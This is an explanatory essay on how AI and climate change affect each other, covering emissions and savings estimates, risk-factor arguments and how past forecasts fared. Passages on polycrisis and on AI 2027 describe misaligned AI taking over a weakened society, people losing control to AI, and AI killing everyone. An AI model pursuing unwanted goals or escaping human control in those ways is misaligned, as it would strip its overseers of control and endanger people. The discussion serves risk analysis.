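AI and climate change could each affect the other, though rankings such as the World Economic Forum's treat them as separate risks. AI's electricity use adds slightly to warming, but AI could cut emissions by several times the amount it adds if enough companies and governments used it for that. Climate change's effect on AI could matter more, because people in a hotter, poorer and more hostile world might develop AI less carefully, though hardly anyone has studied whether they would.

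### How much electricity does AI use?

AI models run in data centres, buildings full of computers that also handle email, video and other online services. These centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to 2026 figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than in 2024. World electricity demand grew by only 3% over the same year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

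In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030, and a year later it raised this only slightly, to 950 TWh, as currentclimatedp's *The IEA Weighs in* notes. The IEA puts their share of world electricity at 1.5% in 2025, and that share would double to about 3% by 2030.

Generating that electricity causes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. AI accounts for only part of this. The IEA now expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, and RiEnergia reports that the agency's figure rises to 500 million if AI is adopted very rapidly. Ten years of emissions at that higher rate would warm the planet by 0.0025°C, by UNEP's rule of thumb. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) gives a higher estimate for AI, 0.4 to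 1.6 billion tonnes a year by 2035, but even a decade of emissions at the top of that range would add less than 0.01°C.

Projections beyond 2030 are uncertain because two trends push energy use in opposite directions. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year. But people increasingly use AI to make videos, reason through long problems and act as an agent, and such requests can each take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The second trend outweighed the first in 2025, when electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, according to the IEA.

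### How much could AI save?

The IEA estimates that existing AI tools could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if people adopted them widely. That is about four times what the agency expects data centres to emit, so achieving a quarter of the savings would offset those emissions. For example, software that controls heating and ventilation can save about 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5 to 10% in transport. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) puts the total savings at around 5% of energy-related emissions and quotes the agency as calling this "far smaller than what is needed".

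Even the quarter isn't assured. In 2025, the IEA saw "no momentum" that would lead to widespread adoption. In its later survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Many also lack usable data. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

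Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, is more optimistic. In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) studied power, meat and dairy, and cars, which together cause nearly half of global emissions. They assumed that new technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills up. They estimated how much AI could speed this up by making the cleaner option cheaper, more attractive or easier to get. AI could improve forecasts so that grids can use more wind and solar power, help researchers design better-tasting meat substitutes and find cheaper battery materials, and persuade more people to share cars.

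Stern's group estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*. That is two to four times the IEA's figure, partly because the IEA counted only existing tools and energy-related emissions, while Stern's group included food and future discoveries. Earlier studies by Microsoft with PwC and Google with BCG estimated cuts of 1.5 to 4% by 2030 and 5 to 10%, respectively. Stern and colleagues point out that those studies weren't peer-reviewed and were produced by companies that sell AI.

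Their own study leaves out two effects that could change the answer. One is rebound, in which people use more of a service when it becomes cheaper or easier to use. If people switch from trains and buses to self-driving cars, AI could raise transport emissions even though each car uses less energy. The other is that AI could help polluting industries, for instance by making oil cheaper to find.

The IEA thinks that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, but that faster economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4%. These effects are about the same size, so it is unclear whether AI will raise or lower energy use. The effect on emissions also depends on where the extra energy comes from. Some American developers are building gas-fired power plants beside their data centres to avoid waiting for grid connections.

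Whether AI raises or lowers emissions overall, government policy matters more. If AI saved 5.4 billion tonnes of emissions every year from 2035 to 2100, the highest annual saving that Stern's group found, it would avoid a little under 0.2°C of warming. UNEP projects that meeting countries' long-term targets would avoid 0.7°C compared with current policies.

### The bet on superintelligence

Some technology leaders hope AI will do much more for the climate than make heating efficient. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for going all in on AI data centres because "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway". A draft book chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, cites his remark as an example of the wider view that people should accept higher emissions now to get a superintelligence that will then solve climate change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,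 also predicted in 2024 that AI would lead to "fixing the climate", but that hope doesn't by itself justify emitting more.

The bet succeeds only if superintelligence arrives soon, does what people want, and finds a solution that people then carry out. Building more data centres today also has to bring it forward by enough to matter. Schmidt's premise is weak as well, because a climate goal can be missed by a little or a lot. The world will exceed 1.5°C, but warming of 2.1°C would still be much better than 2.8°C.

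The hope has some basis, because faster invention would help cut emissions. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by 2050 would come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. Kristian Rönn, an entrepreneur who moved from carbon accounting to AI governance, expects an aligned AI to make climate change far easier to solve. In *Darwinian Demons* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he imagines breakthroughs in fusion power and swarms of robots planting trees in deserts.

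But the draft chapter's best objection is that solving climate change takes more than invention, because huge numbers of people and countries must act against their short-term interests. A superintelligence might recommend a carbon tax, but economists have been recommending one for decades. The chapter also warns that giving a system enough freedom to find new solutions may let it adopt goals that nobody wants. The chapter's doubts about whether superintelligence is near are less convincing now, because they rely on the weaknesses of systems from 2024 and earlier.

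The chapter goes too far when it suggests that the attempt could cause human extinction through climate change. Data centres' emissions are much too small for that. The attempt would do more damage if governments expected it to succeed and so stopped cutting their other emissions. Ten years of all carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate cause roughly 80 times as much warming as ten years of data centre emissions in the IEA's high case. On Toby Ord's estimates, unaligned AI is also 100 times more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, so hurrying towards superintelligence to stop climate change adds to the larger risk.

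### Would a hotter world build AI less carefully?

Climate change could raise the risk from AI indirectly. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the term "existential risk factor" for something that may not threaten humanity directly but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to handle. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to build more dangerous weapons. An AI arms race could be another, because it would discourage cooperation and safety precautions.

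Warming could intensify such a race. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests that warming may increase conflict over water and other resources, and that hostile countries would find it harder to agree on limits for AI. He adds that people suffering badly from climate change might be "desperate to try anything" that could help, and so resist calls to slow a promising technology.

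Some evidence supports the separate links. Studies collected by Richards and colleagues connect bad harvests with conflict, and AI companies already say they can't stop unless their rivals do. But nobody has measured whether climate damage makes AI developers less careful, and it could have the opposite effect. Data centres depend on borrowed money and scarce equipment, and the IEA reports that some data centres in war zones have been attacked. If money and chips ran short, companies might build AI more slowly, which would leave more time for safety research, unless armies took over the remaining resources.

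In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales works out in more detail how several problems could combine. A "polycrisis" is a set of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. The word often refers to climate change, war and economic trouble at once, but Bales considers only harms that AI itself causes, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth. He explicitly leaves out AI's effects on the climate.

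In his model, the harms reinforce each other by weakening society's ability to respond:

- unemployment and inequality cause unrest and weaken governments;
- one emergency after another uses up money, staff and patience, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals;
- rich people can protect themselves, so those with the most power have less reason to act;
- disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

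A society in this state could let a few people take nearly all the power, or gradually lose control by handing too many decisions to AI. A misaligned AI that couldn't take over a healthy society might also be able to take over one that was already falling apart.

The second mechanism fits climate change well, since floods and failed harvests also use up money, staff and patience. Bales' model doesn't include this extension, although he mentions that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

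The argument becomes more conjectural with each step. Several of the harms have already begun. The claim that they reinforce each other relies on historical comparisons and plausible reasoning, and Bales calls the final step to existential catastrophe speculative. He also chose to focus on interactions that make things worse, though he acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation. The pauses after the Hugging Face attack were a modest example of a harm prompting caution. His model is a good list of things to watch, but readers can't use it to estimate how likely a polycrisis is.

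### Would a year's delay lower the total risk?

If an aligned superintelligence could protect people from climate change and nuclear war, delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. McAleese tried to work out whether a delay for more safety research would be worth the added risk. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. For the risks during the delay, he used Ord's estimates for the century. Dividing those by 100 gives the yearly figures in the table.

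| Effect of waiting one year | Change in existential risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Another year of alignment research | −1 |
| Nuclear war | +0.001 |
| Climate change | +0.001 |
| Other environmental damage | +0.001 |
| Natural disasters and natural pandemics | +0.0002 |
| Other dangerous new technologies | about +0.08 |

Without the last row, waiting a year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. Climate change would have to be about 1,000 times more dangerous than Ord thinks to reverse the result on its own. The calculation leaves out deaths that don't threaten humanity's future, but including them would barely strengthen the case for hurrying. One percentage point of extinction risk equals about 82 million expected deaths, while the WHO projects 250,000 deaths a year from climate change.

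McAleese thinks the last row could reverse the result. It covers engineered pandemics and other future dangers, which he combines into a risk of about 8% this century, and an aligned superintelligence might help people survive them. But if that risk is spread evenly over the century, each year of waiting adds only about 0.08 points, roughly a twelfth of the benefit from a year's research. The risk would favour speed only if it were much larger or concentrated in a few years. If the whole 8% fell within the next five years, for example, each year of waiting would add 1.6 points.

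His guess about alignment research is a more serious weakness. If a year of research lowered the risk by 0.1 points instead of 1, waiting would barely offset the other dangers, which add nearly 0.09 points. If research lowered the risk by less than that, delay would increase the total risk. McAleese says an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough, which is true for the comparison with climate change and nuclear war but not when the other technologies are included.

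The benefit of waiting may also change over time. Researchers may solve the easier problems first, so later years would achieve less. But research becomes more useful as AI systems come to resemble the ones that will be dangerous. Computing power could also become so cheap during the wait that many more groups could build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. McAleese would therefore slow down all the most dangerous technologies together and speed up safety research. His figures do not make climate change a good reason to build superintelligence sooner.

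### Who pays, and who can afford to stop?

The two threats also share causes. A power company earns money from burning coal, while people worldwide bear most of the damage. Bales points out that companies may likewise have a reason to use cheap, error-prone AI if other people bear the damage from its accidents. Economists call such harms externalities.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release is a bad deal for society. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion and the release looks profitable to it.

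Competition makes both threats worse. Rönn uses the term "Darwinian demon" for a pressure that rewards someone for behaviour that harms others. He got the idea from computer simulations in which predators became so good at hunting that they ate all their prey and then died out. In Clearer Thinking, he argues that an AI company that pauses will lose investors and talented staff to its rivals. He gives the example of OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in 2023. The company took him back after employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Countries face similar pressure to burn fossil fuels, because each keeps the benefits and shares the warming with everyone else.

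The remedies may differ, though. Coal, oil and gas come from thousands of places, whereas advanced AI chips depend on a handful of designers, one main manufacturer in Taiwan, and a Dutch supplier of the machines that make them. A few governments could control that supply. Rönn's company develops technology for tracking where chips are, so he has a commercial interest in this approach, but the industry is that concentrated. Climate policy has the advantage that solar power is now cheap enough for many people to buy it to save money, while no invention has yet made it profitable to develop AI slowly.

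### The geoengineering dilemma

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014), Seth Baum compares advanced AI with solar geoengineering, an emergency option that would put reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, because either might rescue people from one disaster and cause another. He likens the choice to use either one to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was poor and needed the money for medical treatment might be tempted.

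The main danger of geoengineering is that it could stop suddenly. The particles fall out of the air within years, so people would have to keep replacing them while carbon dioxide went on building up. If a war or pandemic interrupted the work, the warming they had masked would return quickly, perhaps too quickly for farmers to know what to plant. Baum calls this a "double catastrophe" because the warming would hit people already struggling with the war or pandemic.

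Sudden warming may also be hard to avoid, since people might need to continue the injections for centuries. Baum cites estimates that put the chance of nuclear war at 0.1 to 1% a year, or 10 to 63% over a century. Not every nuclear war would stop the injections, but some other disaster could. He concludes that if civilisation could survive ordinary warming but not sudden warming, people might do better to endure ordinary warming, however painful.

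In his starker example for AI, a general AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60% chance of dying out without it. Launching the AI would then seem the better gamble, provided that it removed the other dangers if it worked. That reasoning holds only if the odds are roughly right and waiting wouldn't reveal a safer option, and desperate people may not check either condition.

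People could start geoengineering on a small scale, and if they stopped after masking a tenth of a degree of warming, only that tenth would return. The gamble on AI is different because people could lose control of it all at once.

Cutting emissions leaves less warming for geoengineering to hide and less to return if it stops. Baum thinks it could also reduce the danger from AI by preventing the desperate circumstances in which people might accept that danger. This is plausible, but the effect is probably small for now, since companies are racing to build AI for profit and advantage rather than out of despair about the climate. Schmidt's remark is the closest real example of what Baum feared, because he treated failure on the climate as a reason to build AI faster.

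## How have earlier warnings of bad futures turned out?

Some earlier predictions of disaster failed, as people who dismiss both threats often point out. For example, the famines that a best-selling book predicted for the 1970s never came. But scientists' warnings led governments to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the planet has warmed about as much as most climate models projected, and AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. In general, scientists have predicted physical processes much better than anyone has predicted how people would respond to them.

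To judge a warning fairly, we need to know what someone predicted would happen and by when. We also need some idea of what would have happened if nobody had listened, because a disaster that people prevented looks much like one that was never going to happen.

### The famines of the 1970s

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever governments did, and that the world's death rate would rise substantially. Both predictions were wrong. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed several million people over the next two decades, but the world's death rate fell by roughly a quarter.

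Ehrlich had reasons to worry. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than ever before or since, and India had needed huge shipments of American grain after two bad monsoons. But plant breeders had already developed wheat and rice that yielded far more when farmers gave them enough fertiliser and water. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Birth rates worldwide also fell, from about five children per woman to fewer than two and a half.

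Ehrlich can't take credit for preventing the famines, because the new seeds were spreading before his book came out and he had written that no emergency programme could prevent mass starvation. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, admitted that its scenarios were far off, especially in their timing, but said that it had been too optimistic about the long run. That may turn out to be true, but it is very hard to test because they gave no date.

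In 1980 Ehrlich agreed to a much clearer test, a bet with the economist Julian Simon on whether the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise by 1990. All five fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576. Simon was partly lucky, so the bet does not prove that scarcity is a myth, though people often cite it as proof. Economists later applied the same terms to every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won about 60% of them.

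False alarms can also do harm. The fear of overpopulation that the book helped spread made harsh policies easier to defend. In the mid-1970s, India sterilised more than six million men in a single year, many of them under pressure or by force.

### Is *The Limits to Growth* on course?

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is harder to judge. They built a computer model, World3, that linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its "standard run", industry grows and uses up the richest deposits. Extracting the rest takes more and more machinery, which leaves less for replacing worn-out factories and farm equipment. Industrial output per person peaks early in the 21st century, then food production falls, and eventually the population does too. When the team assumed twice the resources,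 pollution caused the collapse instead.

Critics often wrongly claim that *The Limits to Growth* predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates come from a table showing how long the reserves known at the time would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. The same table had a column for reserves five times as large. The team also ran scenarios in which people limited growth early and nothing collapsed.

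Several researchers have since compared the model with data. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 and again in 2014 that the world was following the standard run closely. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios from a later version of the model. The best fits were a scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with extremely rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. The scenario in which people deliberately stabilise the economy fitted worst. Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model's settings to match recent data and again got a collapse, though some of the peaks came a few years later.

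These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. The scenarios hardly differ before about 2020, so the data mostly confirm that population and industry grew, which almost any model would have shown. A good fit during growth is little evidence of when, or whether, decline will follow. Adjusting the model's settings doesn't solve this problem, because the way its parts are linked makes it overshoot and collapse under a wide range of settings.

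Economists objected to those links from the start. William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that an earlier version of the model had almost no data behind it and left out prices. When copper gets scarce, it becomes more expensive, so people use less of it, recycle more and look for substitutes. The same year, a group at the University of Sussex found that modest but continuing improvements in recycling, exploration and pollution control could postpone or prevent the collapse.

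The collapse projected in the standard run of *The Limits to Growth* hasn't happened, but most of it was projected for later. If industrial output per person keeps growing through the 2030s, the standard run will have been wrong. Supporters could then switch to the run with doubled resources, in which output peaks later, so they should say now which run they are defending.

### The warning that worked

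In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. By the early 1980s, scientists understood the chemistry better and had cut their estimates of the eventual ozone loss to a few percent, and interest in the problem faded.

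In 1985, British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this, because the models left out the reactions of chlorine on the surfaces of icy clouds. The chemists had been right about the cause, but their warning had been too mild.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production over about a decade. Later amendments banned almost all of it. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. In 2022 a UN scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

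The claim that the treaty averted a disaster relies on simulations of a world without it. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of its ozone was gone by 2065. Paul Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the same gases would also have added about 2.5°C of warming by 2100, because CFCs trap heat and because plants damaged by ultraviolet light would have absorbed less carbon. Nobody can observe that world, and production might not have grown by 3% a year for decades. But scientists can test the chemistry against measurements of the real upper atmosphere, where chlorine has fallen since the 1990s and the ozone hole has begun to heal.

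It isn't always this clear whether people averted a disaster. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars fixing computers that might misread the date, and few problems followed. But countries that had done much less also had few problems, so experts still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary.

### Did the old climate models get it right?

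Climate models are the best-tested source of warnings about either threat. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that was sooner. The main analysis leaves out the 2007 IPCC projection because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

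Ten of 17 past climate projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the difference between projected and observed warming could plausibly have been zero, given the uncertainties. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail for two reasons. The physics may be wrong, or people may emit more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap:

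implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. As a made-up example, suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts of forcing, but the world warmed by 0.4°C from 0.8 watts. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the projected and observed figures both give 1.85°C of warming for a doubling. The physics was therefore right, and the modeller had only overestimated emissions. By this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

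The best-known example is the projection James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated warming by about 54%, but it assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because of methane and halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. Correcting for that leaves an overestimate of about 21% (1.54 divided by 1.27), which is within the uncertainty. Part of the error came from the success of the Montreal Protocol, which Hansen could hardly have built into his model.

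Some of the early successes involved luck. Several models from the 1970s warmed too quickly because they ignored the time it takes to heat the oceans, but ignoring every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide roughly cancelled that error. The 17 projections also aren't fully independent, since five come from two papers by Hansen's group. Even so, getting the direction and rough size of the temperature change right was impressive in the early 1970s, when many people thought the world had been cooling for decades.

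Most of the old models also overestimated how fast carbon dioxide would build up, some by a factor of two. The fall in projected warming since 2014 suggests that modellers have recently been too pessimistic about emissions too. But this record covers only average temperature and about 1°C of warming. It is a good reason to trust projections of 2 to 3°C, a weaker reason to trust projections of 5°C, and almost no reason to trust estimates of how many people would die.

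### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Early warnings about superintelligence predicted it much too early. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 20th century. Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of progress instead. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive was nearly right about spending and the price of computing power. But she assumed that better algorithms would add 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%, according to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

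*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent warning. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival and builds AI that speeds up its own research. AI takes over all the company's coding and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. In the race ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. Kokotajlo and colleagues said 2027 was the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

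The AI Futures Project filled its AI 2027 scenario with figures so that people could check it, and in early 2026 it graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing real software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
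| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% is the pace of progress relative to the scenario's predictions, not the share of predictions that came true. If something was predicted to take 12 months and takes 18, progress on that measure is at 67% of the predicted pace. The team averaged such figures across several categories, including computing power, revenue and coding ability. Counting all 15 predictions equally instead gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the team considered less important. On one measure, METR's time horizon, progress was at either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, because the graph the team first published contained an error.

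In the scenario, superintelligence emerges 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or roughly December 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 the team's estimate of the pace was nearer 75%, which would move the window to between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, puts the pace at 70 to 90%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of its time.

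The writers' expectations have changed much more than the grades. By January 2026, according to Antena 3, they had pushed their forecast for superintelligence back to about 2034. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that by 2029 an AI company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They all came to expect AI researchers this capable in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

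Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. A forecast that moves by years after one METR report about one company is not very stable, especially since METR said the true speed-up in Anthropic's progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new dates are possible but puts the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 below 50%. He also asks why it took that report to convince people of what the companies had been saying for months.

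None of this tests how the scenario ends. Its two endings, one hopeful and one in which everybody dies, follow from the same events, so a perfect score on those events would support both equally. The endings differ in whether developers notice that their AI has the wrong goals and stop in time. A separate comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade claims about an AI's alignment the way they grade a test score, at least until something goes badly wrong.

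### What the 2022 forecasters missed

Independent forecasters have underestimated AI too. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on those questions. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to AI results that later happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
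|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results weren't independent, and one mistake, expecting language models to improve more slowly than they did, probably explains them all. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The mistake still matters because the superforecasters gave lower estimates of AI risk partly because they expected slower progress.

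On energy, both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. That shortfall is bad news for climate plans that count on removing carbon later. The energy results also make the experts' better results on AI harder to interpret. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on energy. The AI and energy experts were mostly different people, but a general faith in one's own field could explain both results.

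Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, though not enough to beat assuming that the trend would continue.

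Participants' accuracy on short-range forecasts also didn't indicate whose long-range fears to trust. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate quarter.

Todd finds the same pattern in later forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of the year, and it reached 94% in September. By his count, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. So far, AI's effects on the world have not grown as fast as its test scores, and forecasts of catastrophe depend on both.

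### Events nobody survives

In September 2019 an international panel of health experts warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 appeared within months and killed roughly 15 million in its first two years. The panel could give a sensible range because it had earlier pandemics to draw on, especially the one in 1918. There is no such history for an AI takeover or for 5°C of warming in an industrial world.

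The two simple rules that beat the tournament's forecasters would not work for predicting human extinction. Always predicting "no change" would be correct every year until extinction happened. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen, so their success doesn't show that unlikely events are impossible.

Humanity's long survival does provide evidence about natural dangers. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural dangers had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the probability of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this argument in 2019 to conclude that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

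One objection is that anyone who looks back at human history must belong to a species that survived, however dangerous its past was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot an "anthropic shadow" and argued that people may underestimate any danger that tends to leave no observers. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees, arguing that survival is evidence of safety because people would be much less likely to exist if the past had been very dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues also checked their result against the extinction rates of other mammals and other human species, which don't depend on our survival, and found the figures consistent.

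It hardly matters for AI who is right, because humanity's 200,000 years of survival are no evidence about the risk from a technology that didn't exist for almost all of that time. The few years since are too short a record to rule out even a fairly high risk. If AI had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, people would still have a 95% chance of surviving the first five years.
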